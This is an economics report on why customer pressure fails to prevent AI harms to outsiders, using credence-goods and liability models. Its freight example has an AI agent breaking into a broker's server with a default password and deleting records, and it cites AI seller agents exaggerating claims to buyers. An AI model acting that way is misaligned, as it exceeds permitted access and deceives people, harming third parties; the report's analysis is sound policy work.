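# Harms from AI to people outside the contract between buyer and developer

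## Who is inside the contract, who is outside, and what the argument claims

AI developers earn money from customers, who can complain, claim compensation or leave if the quality is poor. Economists have worked out in some detail when this pressure is enough to make sellers deliver what buyers need, but their results concern only buyers and sellers. AI systems can also harm people who neither bought anything nor signed a contract, and whether customer pressure leads developers to prevent that harm is a separate question.

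In a hypothetical case, a freight company rents an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can run code and use websites without a person approving each step. The agent collects shipping prices every night, and the prices are complete, correct and on time. To reach one price list, it logs in to a small customs broker's server with a default password, and it deletes a week of the broker's records to make room for its own files. The broker has never dealt with the freight company or with the firm that built the agent. The freight company sees a good table of prices and renews its subscription.

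The freight company is the buyer here, and the firm that built the agent is the developer. The broker is an outsider, meaning a person or organisation that suffers harm from an AI system without being a party to the contract for its sale or use. Outside harm is the harm that falls on outsiders. It is all of the harm in this case, though in other cases the buyer suffers too.

The agent is also, at least in part, a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses that term for goods and services whose seller knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. Car repair is its running example. A driver whose car starts again cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or only some oil, and may not know whether the mechanic fitted the part on the bill. Similarly, the freight company can check the prices, but it cannot easily judge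 how thoroughly the developer tested the agent or how much testing such a job needs.

Two protections matter for buyers of credence goods: liability and verifiability. Liability makes a seller responsible for supplying too little. In the strict version in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, an expert cannot supply the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one. Verifiability means that the buyer can observe and prove which quality the seller delivered, so the seller cannot charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. A driver who asks a mechanic for the old parts back is seeking verifiability. For the freight company, liability could be a clause requiring the developer to cover any loss from a faulty agent, and verifiability could be a test record that would stand up in court.

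Economists use "liability" for duties to different groups of people. The credence-goods rule protects the seller's own customers. The entry on accidents in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2024) instead assumes that injurers and victims have no contract with each other, like drivers and pedestrians, or polluting firms and nearby residents. Customer-side liability is a seller's duty to compensate only its own customers for their losses. Liability to outsiders is a duty of the developer or the customer to compensate people outside the contract. Only liability to outsiders would help the broker.

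A seller has a reason to avoid harming its customers even without a legal duty. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, point out that sales may fall if a firm's products harm consumers, which is partly why they think the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. Market discipline is this kind of pressure from customers, who pay less or leave when quality is poor. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence offer effective incentives for responsible AI development, alongside regulation. But the mechanism Polinsky and Shavell describe doesn't apply to the freight company because it depends on harm to the consumer, and the company wasn't harmed.

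Economists call the broker's loss an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the people who decide on a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Pollution is the usual example. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes an aluminium producer whose smoke imposes costs on others that a rational producer and a rational buyer both ignore. The same work therefore concludes that legal rules do not help third parties if the contracting parties may opt out of them, because the contracting parties would do so.

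*Audited Auctions* (2026), a paper on harm from advertising, uses *v* for what a bidder gains from winning an auction and *e* for the effects on the world that the bidder ignores, so the sale adds *v* + *e* to total welfare. The auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest *v*, regardless of *e*. If *e* is negative and large enough, the sale does more harm than good, and there is no limit to the net harm. Because *v* already includes the bidder's own altruism and sense of fairness, any concern for strangers that changes what the bidder will pay is reflected in the price, and *e* covers only the remaining effects.

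### Four routes to outside harm

A customer may use the system against other people. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of facial recognition, which Microsoft itself had warned could be used to violate privacy or suppress political speech. A developer might prefer to build a version that nobody can misuse, but if no court can hold it liable and no regulation applies, the safeguards may cost it more than they bring in. A customer who wants to track political opponents will pay more for the system without the safeguard, so market discipline works against including it.

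In the freight case, nobody intended harm, and the damage was a by-product of good service. Ordinary products can also harm people who didn't buy them. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' occupants. Their AI example is software that estimates the risk posed by people awaiting trial, whose biases are more likely to hurt the accused than the public bodies that buy the software.

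*Toolflation* (2026) describes a subtler case. In its experimental markets, AI agents acting for sellers described software tools to AI agents acting for buyers. Every model used as a seller made some inflated claims without being told to exaggerate, though the inflation stayed mild in sixteen of the twenty markets. Where it was severe, the most capable tool got less than a fifth of the buyers' choices, while tools that could answer almost nothing got between a quarter and two fifths. The seller's agent was helpful to its own user and gave that user honest information, but it misled the buyers, who are outside the contract under which the seller uses the agent.

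Harm can also occur before there is anything to buy. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Weil, a law professor, says that training advanced AI systems, as well as deploying them, puts third parties at risk. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server during a test, there is no customer to withhold a fee or invoke a warranty. Future customers who hear of the incident may think less of the developer, but they have lost nothing from it.

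The last way AI can harm outsiders is through the combined effect of many uses, or through one failure large enough to affect a whole society. Askell and colleagues mention a loss of trust in online sources, which is hard to trace to any one company. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) contains a formal model of people handing more and more of their thinking to AI. Each person takes the overall level of systemic risk as given, and so ignores the small amount their own use adds. Each also counts the future value of their own skills, but not what those skills contribute to everybody's ability to catch errors in AI output. Decisions that each look sensible can therefore add up to a bad result. The most extreme cases are catastrophes such as loss of control and severe misuse, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as possible externalities.

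Catastrophes are only partly outside the contract. Askell and colleagues note that companies will not treat a failure as external if it also harms them or their consumers, though they may still give it too little weight. Weil makes much the same point about extinction. A developer that destroyed the world would die too, so it has some reason to avoid doing so, but a far weaker reason than the deaths of eight billion people would warrant.

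This report groups harms by whether there is a buyer and what the buyer wants, because these determine how much customer pressure there can be. So a malfunction in testing and a malfunction in service count separately, even though the same fault might cause both. A single event can also cause harm by more than one route. Existing lists of AI risks group them differently. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a scheme that divides risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

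### The argument in steps

1. Under certain conditions, a market for credence goods works well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that if customers are alike, if a customer who accepts a diagnosis also accepts the treatment, and if either liability or verifiability holds, the market solves the problem of dishonest experts at no cost.
2. That result needs the buyer to bear the loss from poor quality. Only buyers and sellers have payoffs in the model. Buyers pay for quality because it spares them a loss, or the seller supplies it because the law protects them from that loss.
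3. Some of the harm from AI falls on outsiders.
4. An outsider's loss does not reduce what the system is worth to the buyer, and a duty owed only to the buyer does not cover it.
5. So even perfect protection of customers leaves outside harm unpriced, and a developer that answers only to its customers will spend less on care than the total harm would justify.

The theorem remains true, but it has no term for the broker. The next step in testing the argument is to add that term to the model.

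The third of the five steps is the most plainly factual. People dispute how much harm falls outside the contract, but few would deny the step outright. The Berkman Klein Center's *Priority AI risks* (2026) describes an expert study at MIT that points to a gap in accountability, in which those who bear the greatest risk are not those with the greatest power or obligation to address it. This is secondhand expert opinion, and it does not measure the share of losses that outsiders bear.

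The argument also concerns only one source of incentives, and it identifies a kind of harm that this source gives a developer no reason to prevent. A developer may still take a lot of care, for its customers' sake or because its staff do not want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they were motivated only by profit, but they say that they do not find this plausible and use it as a kind of worst case.

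### Hidden quality is a different problem

Askell and colleagues distinguish this argument from the more familiar complaint that buyers of AI cannot tell good systems from bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock on the agent's access to other people's servers would cost the developer $3,000 a year for each customer. It would save the freight company an expected $500 a year and save strangers an expected $10,000. The lock is worth having, since the total expected savings of $10,500 exceed its cost. But even if the freight company knew all these figures, it would pay at most $500 for the lock. A developer that installed it anyway would have to absorb the other $2,500 or raise its price and risk losing the customer to a rival.

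If the two savings were swapped, the lock would save the freight company $10,000 and strangers $500. The company would then be willing to pay $3,000 for the lock, but if it cannot see whether the lock is there, the developer can take the money and leave the lock out. This is a problem of hidden quality, which has known solutions. Proof that the lock exists would solve it. Customer-side liability would too, because a developer that owes the freight company its losses will spend $3,000 to avoid paying $10,000.

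Neither remedy works with the original figures. If the developer is liable only for harm to the customer, it will not spend $3,000 to avoid paying $500. Proving to the customer exactly what the lock does also fails, because the customer can then see that it mostly protects somebody else. An AI agent may well have both problems, hidden quality and an externality, in which case a certificate or an audit for buyers can solve the first but leaves the second unchanged.

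### Replies and evidence

There are three objections to the conclusion. The first is that customers care about other people, so they will pay more for systems that don't harm strangers, or refuse to buy systems that do. The second is that liability can cover harm to outsiders, through court awards of the kind Weil proposes or through the scheme proposed on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), which would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what one of them could pay. The third is that safety that customers buy for themselves may also protect everyone else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which only the firms that use an AI model bear the losses from accidents. The provider still gains from making the model safer, because those firms will pay higher fees.

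Formal models can establish whether the argument's conclusion follows and which assumption it depends on, but not how large the gap is in any real market. Laboratory markets put people in the positions these models describe, with money at stake. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran one with 936 participants and found that liability had a crucial effect and verifiability at best a minor one. In theory either should be enough, so the result is a good reason not to rely on theory alone. An experiment that adds a bystander can measure how much buyers and sellers will give up to avoid harming a third person, though only for small sums.

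Field studies cover established industries in which buyer and seller both gain at someone else's expense. These studies involve real money and real competition, but their results are hard to apply to AI. Contracts, insurance policies and laws state who must pay whom, without showing whether the duty to pay changes what developers do. Records of AI incidents can confirm that outsiders get hurt and how, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm without a count of all the uses that went well.

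## The credence-goods result when someone else bears the loss

Working through the short proof of the theorem in the first step of the argument with numbers shows where it depends on the buyer's own loss. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, each customer has a problem that is either minor or serious. He knows he has a problem and the probability *h* that it is serious, but only an expert can find out which kind it is. The expert then supplies either a cheap treatment, which fixes only minor problems, or an expensive one, which fixes both kinds. The customer gains *v* if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't.

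| | Customer needs the cheap treatment | Customer needs the expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets the cheap treatment | *v* | 0 |
| Customer gets the expensive treatment | *v* | *v* |

Three of the four outcomes look the same to the customer. Only a customer who had a serious problem and got the cheap treatment discovers what he needed and what he received. An expert can therefore cheat by undertreating (supplying the cheap treatment for a serious problem), overtreating (supplying the expensive treatment for a minor one) or overcharging (billing for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one).

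Proposition 1 assumes homogeneity (all customers have the same *h* and the same *v*) and commitment (nobody seeks a second opinion after the diagnosis). It also assumes either liability, which rules out undertreatment, or verifiability, which rules out overcharging. None of the four assumptions forbids overtreatment, so the proof has to show that experts won't want to overtreat.

### Why equal markups make the seller honest

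Suppose a successful car repair is worth 100 to the customer, the two treatments cost the expert 20 and 40, and the chance of a serious problem is 25%. The diagnosis is free, and competition has pushed each price down to cost. With an honest expert, the customer pays 20 three times out of four and 40 otherwise, an average of 25, so he nets 75. If the expert always supplies the cheap treatment, he pays 20 for a 75% chance of a working car and nets 55. If she always supplies the expensive one, he pays 40 for a car that is certain to work and nets 60.

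Under verifiability, an expert can charge only for what she supplied, so her profit on each treatment is its markup, the price minus the cost. She will supply everybody with whichever treatment, cheap or expensive, has the higher markup. When the markups are equal, she has nothing to gain from a false diagnosis. Experts post their prices in advance, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that customers know the costs (a very strong assumption, as they say), so customers can work out from the prices how an expert will behave.

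Experts also have a reason to choose equal markups. An expert who charges 20 for the cheap treatment and 50 for the expensive one makes nothing on the first and 10 on the second, so she always supplies the expensive one. A customer who realizes this expects to net 50. If she charged 45 and 65 instead, both markups would be 25 and she would diagnose honestly. The customer would pay 50 on average and still net 50, while the expert's profit per customer would rise from 10 to 25. The extra 15 is what she saves, on average, by not supplying expensive treatments to customers who don't need them.

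An expert who undertreats can gain in the same way. At prices of 30 and 40, she always supplies the cheap treatment, and the customer nets 45. At prices of 50 and 70, she would be honest, and her profit would rise from 10 to 30 while the customer still netted 45. With two or more experts, competition drives the markups to zero and the customer gets the full 75. A monopolist would also be honest, but she would charge 95 and 115 and keep the 75 herself.

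The gain from ending undertreatment depends on the customer's loss. Fixing a serious problem is worth 100 to him and costs only 20 more than failing to fix it, so whenever an expert stops undertreating, the two of them have 80 more to share. In the proof, this is the condition that *v* is larger than the difference between the two costs.

Liability leads to the same result in a different way. If customers can't see which treatment they got, an expert will always charge the higher price, so only that price matters. She has no reason to overtreat, because the expensive treatment costs her more and earns her nothing extra, and the law stops her from undertreating. Competition sets the price at 25, and the customer again nets 75. With neither protection, experts give everyone the cheap treatment and customers expect it, so the price falls to 20 and the customer nets 55. If the chance of a serious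 problem were 85%, the cheap treatment would be worth only 15 to the customer, less than it costs to provide, and the market would shut down.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves question how far this result carries over to real markets. They say the homogeneity assumption is, strictly speaking, never true. The theorem may require the same absolute markup on a fuse as on an engine, which few drivers would accept. The result also relies on experts choosing the right treatment when they would earn the same from the wrong one.

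*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) applies the theory to expert work done with AI and argues that a buyer who checks the work with a similar AI model will tend to miss the errors that the two models share. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and declares this interest in the paper. The paper also derives the payment a provider must promise if the work fails, which equals the client's loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If a client would lose 100 and has an even chance of proving the failure, the provider must promise 200. The formula includes only the client's loss.

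### Moving the loss to an outsider

The following variant is a constructed example and doesn't come from Dulleck and Kerschbamer. An AI agent comes in a cheap version, which costs 20 per task, and a careful version, which costs 40. Both always do the job, which is worth 100 to the buyer. A quarter of the tasks are hazardous. In those, the cheap version causes an outsider a loss of 200, while the careful version harms nobody.

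At competitive prices, the buyer nets 80 from the cheap version and the outsider loses 50 on average, a quarter of 200, for a joint gain of 30. If the buyer used the careful version for the hazardous tasks and the cheap one for the rest, the buyer would net 75 and the outsider would lose nothing, for a joint gain of 75. Using the careful version for every task would be wasteful, but it would still produce a joint gain of 60, twice what the market produces.

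| Protection for the buyer | Original model: buyer's gain | Constructed variant: buyer's gain | Constructed variant: joint gain of buyer and outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 | 80 | 30 |
| Liability only | 75 | 80 | 30 |
| Verifiability only | 75 | 80 | 30 |
| Both | 75 | 80 | 30 |

Customer-side liability never constrains the seller in the variant, because it only requires the seller to fix the customer's own problem, and the cheap version always does that. The single zero in the table of the customer's gains is now 100, so a customer who sued would have no loss to show.

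Verifiability helps the buyer to pick the cheap version, because the buyer can be sure of paying 20 for the version that costs 20, rather than risk paying 40 for the careful version and receiving the cheap one. A seller who used the careful version for hazardous tasks could offer the buyer a gain of at most 75, so a rival selling only the cheap version would win the customer by offering 80. A monopolist would also sell only the cheap version, since it could extract 80 that way and only 75 by being careful.

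The proof fails because its condition on the customer's loss no longer holds. In the original model, undertreatment saved 20 and cost the customer 100, so the buyer and seller could share a gain from stopping it. In the variant, it saves 20 and costs the buyer nothing, so stopping it would cost the pair 20. They would make the same deal if the outsider's loss were 2,000 instead of 200, although the joint result would then be a loss of 420 per task. The net harm has no upper limit, as with the auctions in *Audited Auctions*.

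Another difference from car repair is that the buyer of the cheap agent never notices anything, whereas a driver whose serious problem got a cheap treatment finds out when the car won't start. *Contesting fake news* (2025) takes the term "label credence goods" from a 2020 survey by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, who use it for goods with attributes that buyers can't detect even after consuming them. Even a reliable label, like proof of the lock in the freight example, wouldn't make a self-interested buyer pay 20 more.

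An outsider who knew of the danger could pay the buyer the extra 20 and still be 180 better off. But the customs broker in the freight example doesn't know that a stranger's agent is about to delete its records, so it can't make the offer.

The buyer would choose the careful version if it bore enough of the harm. In a hazardous task, that version costs 20 more and prevents a loss of 200, so a buyer that knows the task is hazardous chooses it once its share of the loss exceeds 20/200, or 10%. A buyer that had to pick one version for all tasks would compare an extra 20 per task with its share of an average loss of 50, and would choose the careful version only if its share exceeded 40%. The seller's knowledge of which tasks are hazardous is therefore valuable to a buyer that bears, say, 15% of the harm. For such a buyer the original theorem applies again, and equal markups or liability will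 lead the seller to report honestly whether a task is hazardous.

### Care as a matter of degree

Developers usually choose how much to spend on care, and the shortfall then depends on how quickly care reduces harm. In a second constructed example, a developer that spends *x* on care leaves an expected harm of 10,000/(1 + *x*). Spending nothing leaves 10,000, spending 9 leaves 1,000, and spending 99 leaves 100. A decision-maker who bears a share *s* of the harm will minimise

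*x* + *s* × 10,000/(1 + *x*).

One more unit of care costs 1 and saves the decision-maker *s* × 10,000/(1 + *x*)². The decision-maker stops spending when that saving falls to 1, at *x* = 100√*s* − 1. The total cost to society is the spending plus all remaining harm, whoever bears it.

| Share of harm borne (*s*) | Spending on care | Remaining harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 100 | 199 |
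| 25% | 49 | 200 | 249 |
| 10% | 31 | 316 | 347 |
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| 0.01% or less | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the table, a decision-maker who bears 1% of the harm produces a total cost about five times the minimum. Without any care the cost would be 10,000, so even this small share achieves about 92% of the possible saving. Market discipline can therefore work fairly well with a small stake if the first precautions are cheap and effective. Below a share of one in 10,000, however, even the first unit of care costs decision-makers more than it saves them, so they spend nothing.

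Halving *s* raises the remaining harm by about 41% in this formula, and by more in some others. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues, 2019) studies internet-connected devices that attackers can take over, and assumes that the risk falls exponentially with the effort spent on security. If a buyer in this model protects the device only to avoid a fine, halving the fine doubles the remaining risk, as long as the buyer still makes some effort. Nobody has shown which formula describes how care reduces harm from AI systems, so the figure of 1,009 is an illustration of the mechanism and not an estimate.

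### A billion customers who would all suffer

In a catastrophe, customers are among the victims, but they would still pay far too little for safety, even if the developer had a billion customers. This is because each customer decides about one purchase and bears only a tiny part of the harm that this purchase adds.

Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, model goods that damage the environment. Each purchase by one of *n* consumers causes a harm *Z* that everyone shares equally, so the buyer bears *Z*/*n*. A purely selfish consumer buys whenever she values the good at more than its price plus *Z*/*n*. As *n* grows, *Z*/*n* shrinks towards zero, and so does its effect on what selfish consumers buy.

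Suppose a careful AI system costs 20 more than a careless one, and each purchase of a careless system adds 200 to the expected harm, which a billion customers share equally. A customer who buys the careless system saves 20 and adds 0.0000002 to her own expected loss. If all billion customers buy it, each saves 20 but has an expected loss of 200. A single customer who bought the careful system instead would pay 20 more and still have an expected loss of almost exactly 200, because everyone else would still buy the careless one.

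The argument for customer pressure fails even if the catastrophe is very large. Suppose it would cost each of the billion customers 1 million, and one purchase raises its probability by 2 in 10 trillion. That purchase adds 200 to the total expected harm but, as before, only 0.0000002 to the buyer's own. She may rightly be terrified of the catastrophe, but she has no selfish reason to pay because her payment hardly changes the probability. Her share of the harm is one billionth, far below the one in 10,000 at which spending begins in the formula for care.

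Economists call this free-riding. Each customer benefits from the safety that others pay for, whether or not she pays herself. It doesn't arise when the risk comes from the customer's own unit, such as a brake fault in her car, because she bears her part of the danger in full and can remove it by buying a better car. With a shared catastrophe, she is a party to one contract and an outsider to 999,999,999 others. Free-riding is also weaker when a buyer acts for many people. A government that represented a fifth of the billion customers and cared about its citizens would count 40 of the 200, enough to justify paying the extra 20.

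Real consumers aren't purely selfish, and Fosgerau and Weibull mainly study consumers with a moral motive. Such a consumer considers what would happen to her if other people followed her buying rule with probability κ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how moral she is. She gives the harm a weight of 1/*n* + κ(*n* − 1)/*n*. In a large population this is practically κ, so the number of customers hardly matters. Fosgerau and Weibull cite laboratory estimates that put the mean of κ at 0.13. A buyer with that κ, slightly above the 10% threshold, would count 26 of the 200 in harm and pay the extra 20.

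This reply is serious because ordinary decency could be enough in some markets. But it depends on the numbers. If the careful system cost 30 more, the threshold would be 15% and the average buyer would not meet it. The estimates also have a standard deviation of 0.14, as large as the mean, so many buyers are probably well below 10% and would keep buying the careless system.

Moral buyers also need information about harm. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, a consumer who can't tell how harmful a particular product is assumes that it causes the average harm. Such a consumer might buy fewer AI systems overall, but wouldn't pay extra for a less harmful one. Verifiability can therefore help protect outsiders, provided that buyers care about them.

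The moral test also works best when the buyer shares in the harm. The buyer considers what she would suffer if others did the same, and everyone suffers from a damaged environment. But a freight company might well conclude that it would be unharmed if all freight companies used careless agents, because the damage falls on brokers. It would have to imagine itself in the broker's place, which the model doesn't include. In addition, many buyers of AI are companies, and estimates from individuals in a laboratory may not describe how companies buy.

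### When safety for customers protects outsiders too

Another reply is that outsiders will often be protected even though customers pay only for their own protection. An agent that deletes a stranger's files because it doesn't check what it is deleting will sooner or later delete its user's files. A model with a general tendency to deceive people will deceive customers too. If harmful dispositions are general, customers will pay developers to remove them, and everyone else will benefit for free. How well this works depends on whether the interests of buyers and outsiders coincide, are unrelated or conflict.

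The reply is strong where the buyer's and the outsider's losses coincide. Suppose that in hazardous tasks the cheap agent costs its buyer 21 as well as costing the outsider 200. The buyer will pay 20 for the careful version to avoid losing 21, and this spares the outsider the whole 200, even though the buyer didn't consider that loss. The buyer bears less than 10% of the combined loss, but this is enough because its own loss exceeds the cost of preventing it. If the level of care can vary, a buyer who bears half of all the harm brings the total cost to 211, close to the minimum of 199. Tsoy's supply chain is an example of this case, since the firms that use a model bear the accident losses and pay more for a safer one.

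Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it against attackers. A successful attack costs the firm money and also harms outsiders, whose losses the firm ignores. For financial services, Choi assumes that outsiders lose as much as the firm does. To limit its own losses, the firm cuts the chance of a successful attack from 1 to 0.63 for the exposure that AI adds. By Choi's formulas, a planner who also counted the outsiders' losses would cut it to 0.45.

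The firm would also use AI much more widely than a regulator would like. Its deployment is 1.84 on Choi's scale, while a regulator able to control only deployment would set it at 0.26. These numbers are illustrative, because Choi assumes the outsiders' losses and uses industry data only to rank sectors by the cost of a breach. They do show that a firm's self-interest can give outsiders real protection that is still too little. In the same model, a firm whose own expected losses are small enough spends nothing on security, which leaves outsiders with no protection.

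The internet-connected devices that Chattopadhyay and colleagues study are a good example of buyers' interests being unrelated to those of outsiders. Attackers took over such devices and used them to disrupt services such as Twitter, but neither the owners nor the manufacturers were known to suffer. In the model, a buyer who faces no fine puts no effort into security, and the seller earns most by building in as little security as possible. A manufacturer could fix every fault its customers complained about and still leave the weakness that attackers exploit. If buyers are fined when attackers take over their devices, a secure device becomes worth paying for, at least to buyers who are bad at securing it themselves, and these buyers' interests start to coincide with those of outsiders.

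Whether customers' interests coincide with outsiders' or are unrelated to them depends, for AI agents, on how the agent's behaviour generalises. Training an agent not to delete its user's files might make it careful with everyone's files, or it might teach the agent to recognise its user's files and be careful only with those. Customers would be equally happy with either result, so pressure from them gives the developer no reason to find out which one the training produced.

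Making care cheaper helps greatly when the buyer's interests are unrelated to those of outsiders. If the careful agent cost no more than the cheap one, the buyer would have no reason to object to it, and a developer with any concern for outsiders would supply it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's assumption about experts who earn the same either way would then be enough to protect outsiders.

It isn't enough when interests conflict, because the buyer then gains from the behaviour that hurts the outsider. Suppose the cheap agent's intrusions earn its buyer an extra 15 in each hazardous task. The buyer now gives up 35 by choosing the careful version, 20 in price and 15 in lost gains, and must bear 17.5% of the outsider's loss before it will switch. Even if the two versions cost the same, the buyer would prefer the harmful one by 15. The customer who wants facial recognition for tracking political opponents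 is in this position, and so are sellers whose agents win sales by exaggerating. Stronger customer protection can do damage in these cases, because a buyer that can better check and enforce what it paid for is more likely to get a system that serves it at other people's expense.

Insured patients' interests conflict with their insurer's over some treatments and partly coincide over others, an effect that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe but leave out of their model. Because these patients don't bear the full social cost of their treatment, they worry less about overtreatment. They may even ask for treatments that are pleasant or have useful side effects, such as massages or vitamins, at the expense of whoever funds the insurance. But they have their own reason to refuse unnecessary chemotherapy, because its side effects are harsh, and their refusal also saves the insurer money. A single AI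 agent could create the same mix of conflicting and shared interests between its customers and outsiders. Customers might press the developer to stop the agent from leaking anyone's data, including their own, but pay extra for it to keep exaggerating on their behalf.

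## Models in which customers or developers must pay outsiders

The buyer of the cheap agent ignores the outsider's loss because nobody makes the buyer pay for it. The law can change this by giving the outsider a claim against the buyer, the developer or both. Economists usually study such claims as part of product liability, the rules on who pays when a product hurts someone. They give different reasons for compensating bystanders than for compensating customers.

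Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, and a safety feature costing 5 would remove the risk. A customer who would bear the loss and knows the risk expects to lose 10 without the feature, so he will pay 5 for it even if the manufacturer isn't liable. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) says that well-functioning markets largely internalise injuries to consumers, meaning that the people who decide also bear the cost. The case for making manufacturers compensate their own customers therefore rests mostly on customers being poorly informed. A customer who believes the risk is 2% will pay at most 2 for the feature, but a manufacturer that must compensate him for the loss will install it whatever he believes.

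Better information isn't enough when the loss would fall on a bystander, as with the lock on the freight company's agent. The case for compensating the bystander rests instead on the externality.

### Customers who must pay and can

Hay and Spier ask who should pay when a consumer harms somebody else while using a product, as when a lawnmower flings a stone into a neighbour's eye. In their model, competing manufacturers offer products at different prices and levels of safety. Customers choose among them, decide how many units to buy and decide how carefully to use them. The chance of an accident, π(*x*, *y*), falls with the manufacturer's spending on safety, *x*, and with the customer's spending on care, *y*. An accident costs a third party *d*. Leaving aside other production costs, each unit costs society

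*x* + *y* + π(*x*, *y*) × *d*.

A customer who must compensate the victim pays the same sum. Competition pushes the price down to *x*, he spends *y* himself, and he expects to pay π × *d* in damages. Keeping his own costs down also keeps society's costs down, so he looks for the right safety features, takes the right amount of care and buys only as many units as are worth their full cost. Manufacturers owe outsiders nothing under this rule, but they still build safe products because their customers will pay for them.

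So market discipline can protect outsiders once customers are liable to them. The freight company would pay $3,000 for the lock that saves it $500 and saves strangers $10,000, because without it the company would now owe the strangers $10,000. It would also have a reason to drop a developer whose agents kept breaking into other people's servers. This seriously qualifies the argument about customer pressure, because that pressure fails to protect outsiders only as long as customers can leave the harm to others. But Hay and Spier's result requires customers to see how safe a product is, to have enough money for the damages and to face a claim every time they cause harm, and all three conditions are doubtful for AI.

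### Customers who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that are "judgment proof", or unable to pay in full the damages they owe. In the example, a customer with only 30 to lose expects to pay 3 in damages without the feature, so he won't spend 5 on it. He would buy it only if he had assets of more than 50.

The customer will also use the product too much. Suppose a use is worth 4 more to him than the product's price. He expects to pay 3 in damages, so he gains 1. The bystander expects to lose 10 and recover 3, so together they are worse off by 6.

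In the earlier formula for care, having few assets has the same effect as bearing a small share of the harm. A firm that can pay for only a quarter of the damage it might do will cause twice as much harm as one that can pay for all of it. AI agents may make such cases more common, because a two-person company can rent an agent capable of damaging much larger firms.

The customer's care also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes. Under negligence, he pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. Suppose checking the agent's work takes effort that he values at 5 and cuts the risk of an accident from 10% to 4%. Under strict liability, checking saves him 6% of his assets on average, so he will check only if he has more than 83. Under negligence, checking frees him from all damages and saves him 10% of his assets on average, so he needs only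 50. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that negligence can lead to more care when care takes effort, but strict liability leads to more care when care costs money.

A rich customer may be as careless as a poor one if his victims rarely find him. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof one, though earlier writers had used the terms interchangeably. A customer who has 100 but pays for only three accidents in ten expects to lose 3, the same as a customer with 30 who always pays. In the freight example, the customs broker may never learn whose agent deleted its records.

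The state can require people to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance before they do something risky. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that such requirements can lead people to reduce risk, but may also keep some people with few assets out of activities they ought to take part in. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't. An insurer of AI agents would therefore need to know how each customer sets up and supervises them.

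### Making the manufacturer cover the shortfall

Hay and Spier propose "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the customer pays as much of the damages as he can and the manufacturer pays the rest. If the customer has 30, the manufacturer owes the other 70. The manufacturer expects to pay 7 for each unit it sells without the feature, and because competition leaves it no profit to absorb this, it adds 7 to the price. Going without the feature then costs the customer 10, with 7 in the price and 3 in expected damages, so he prefers to pay 5 for the feature.

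| Who must pay the bystander | Customer's expected cost without the feature | Customer's cost with the feature | Does he buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 5 | No |
| Customer, who has 100 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Customer, who has 30 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Customer pays 30, manufacturer pays 70 | 10 | 5 | Yes |

Residual liability corrects the design of the product and the number sold, but the customer is still too careless in using it, because he has only 30 at stake. If the manufacturer owed all 100, the customer would have no reason to be careful. Hay and Spier make the customer pay first because he can see the safety features when he buys, while the manufacturer usually can't see or control what he does afterwards. That reason is weaker for a developer that runs its model on its own servers, because it may be able to monitor customers and cut them off.

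Hay and Spier also find two cases in which residual liability distorts the market, both because the manufacturer can't tell its customers apart. In one, customers differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause harm of $300 each and value it at $310.01. If manufacturers owe nothing, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is efficient, because even the harmful customers value the product at a cent more than the $310 total of its production cost and the harm they cause.

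Now suppose the manufacturer must pay for the harm and the customers have no assets. The average harm is $3, so the price rises to $13 and the harmless customers leave. The price then rises to $310 because only the harmful customers remain.

Hay and Spier chose these numbers to make the effect stark, but it depends on which customers are more sensitive to price. If a higher price mainly drives away harmful customers, residual liability does better than holding customers alone liable. With AI, price sensitivity probably varies by use. A government that wants to track its opponents may pay almost any price, while a careless hobbyist may stop buying after a small increase. A developer that can identify dangerous customers can avoid the problem by refusing them or charging them more.

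In the other case, customers differ in how much they could pay in damages, and only they know how much. Suppose the best safety design costs 5 and leaves a 2% chance of a loss of 100. Customers with no assets should pay 7 for it: 5 for the design and 2 for the manufacturer's expected damages. Solvent customers will pay any damages themselves, so they should pay only 5. But if manufacturers offered that price to solvent customers, everyone would claim to be solvent.

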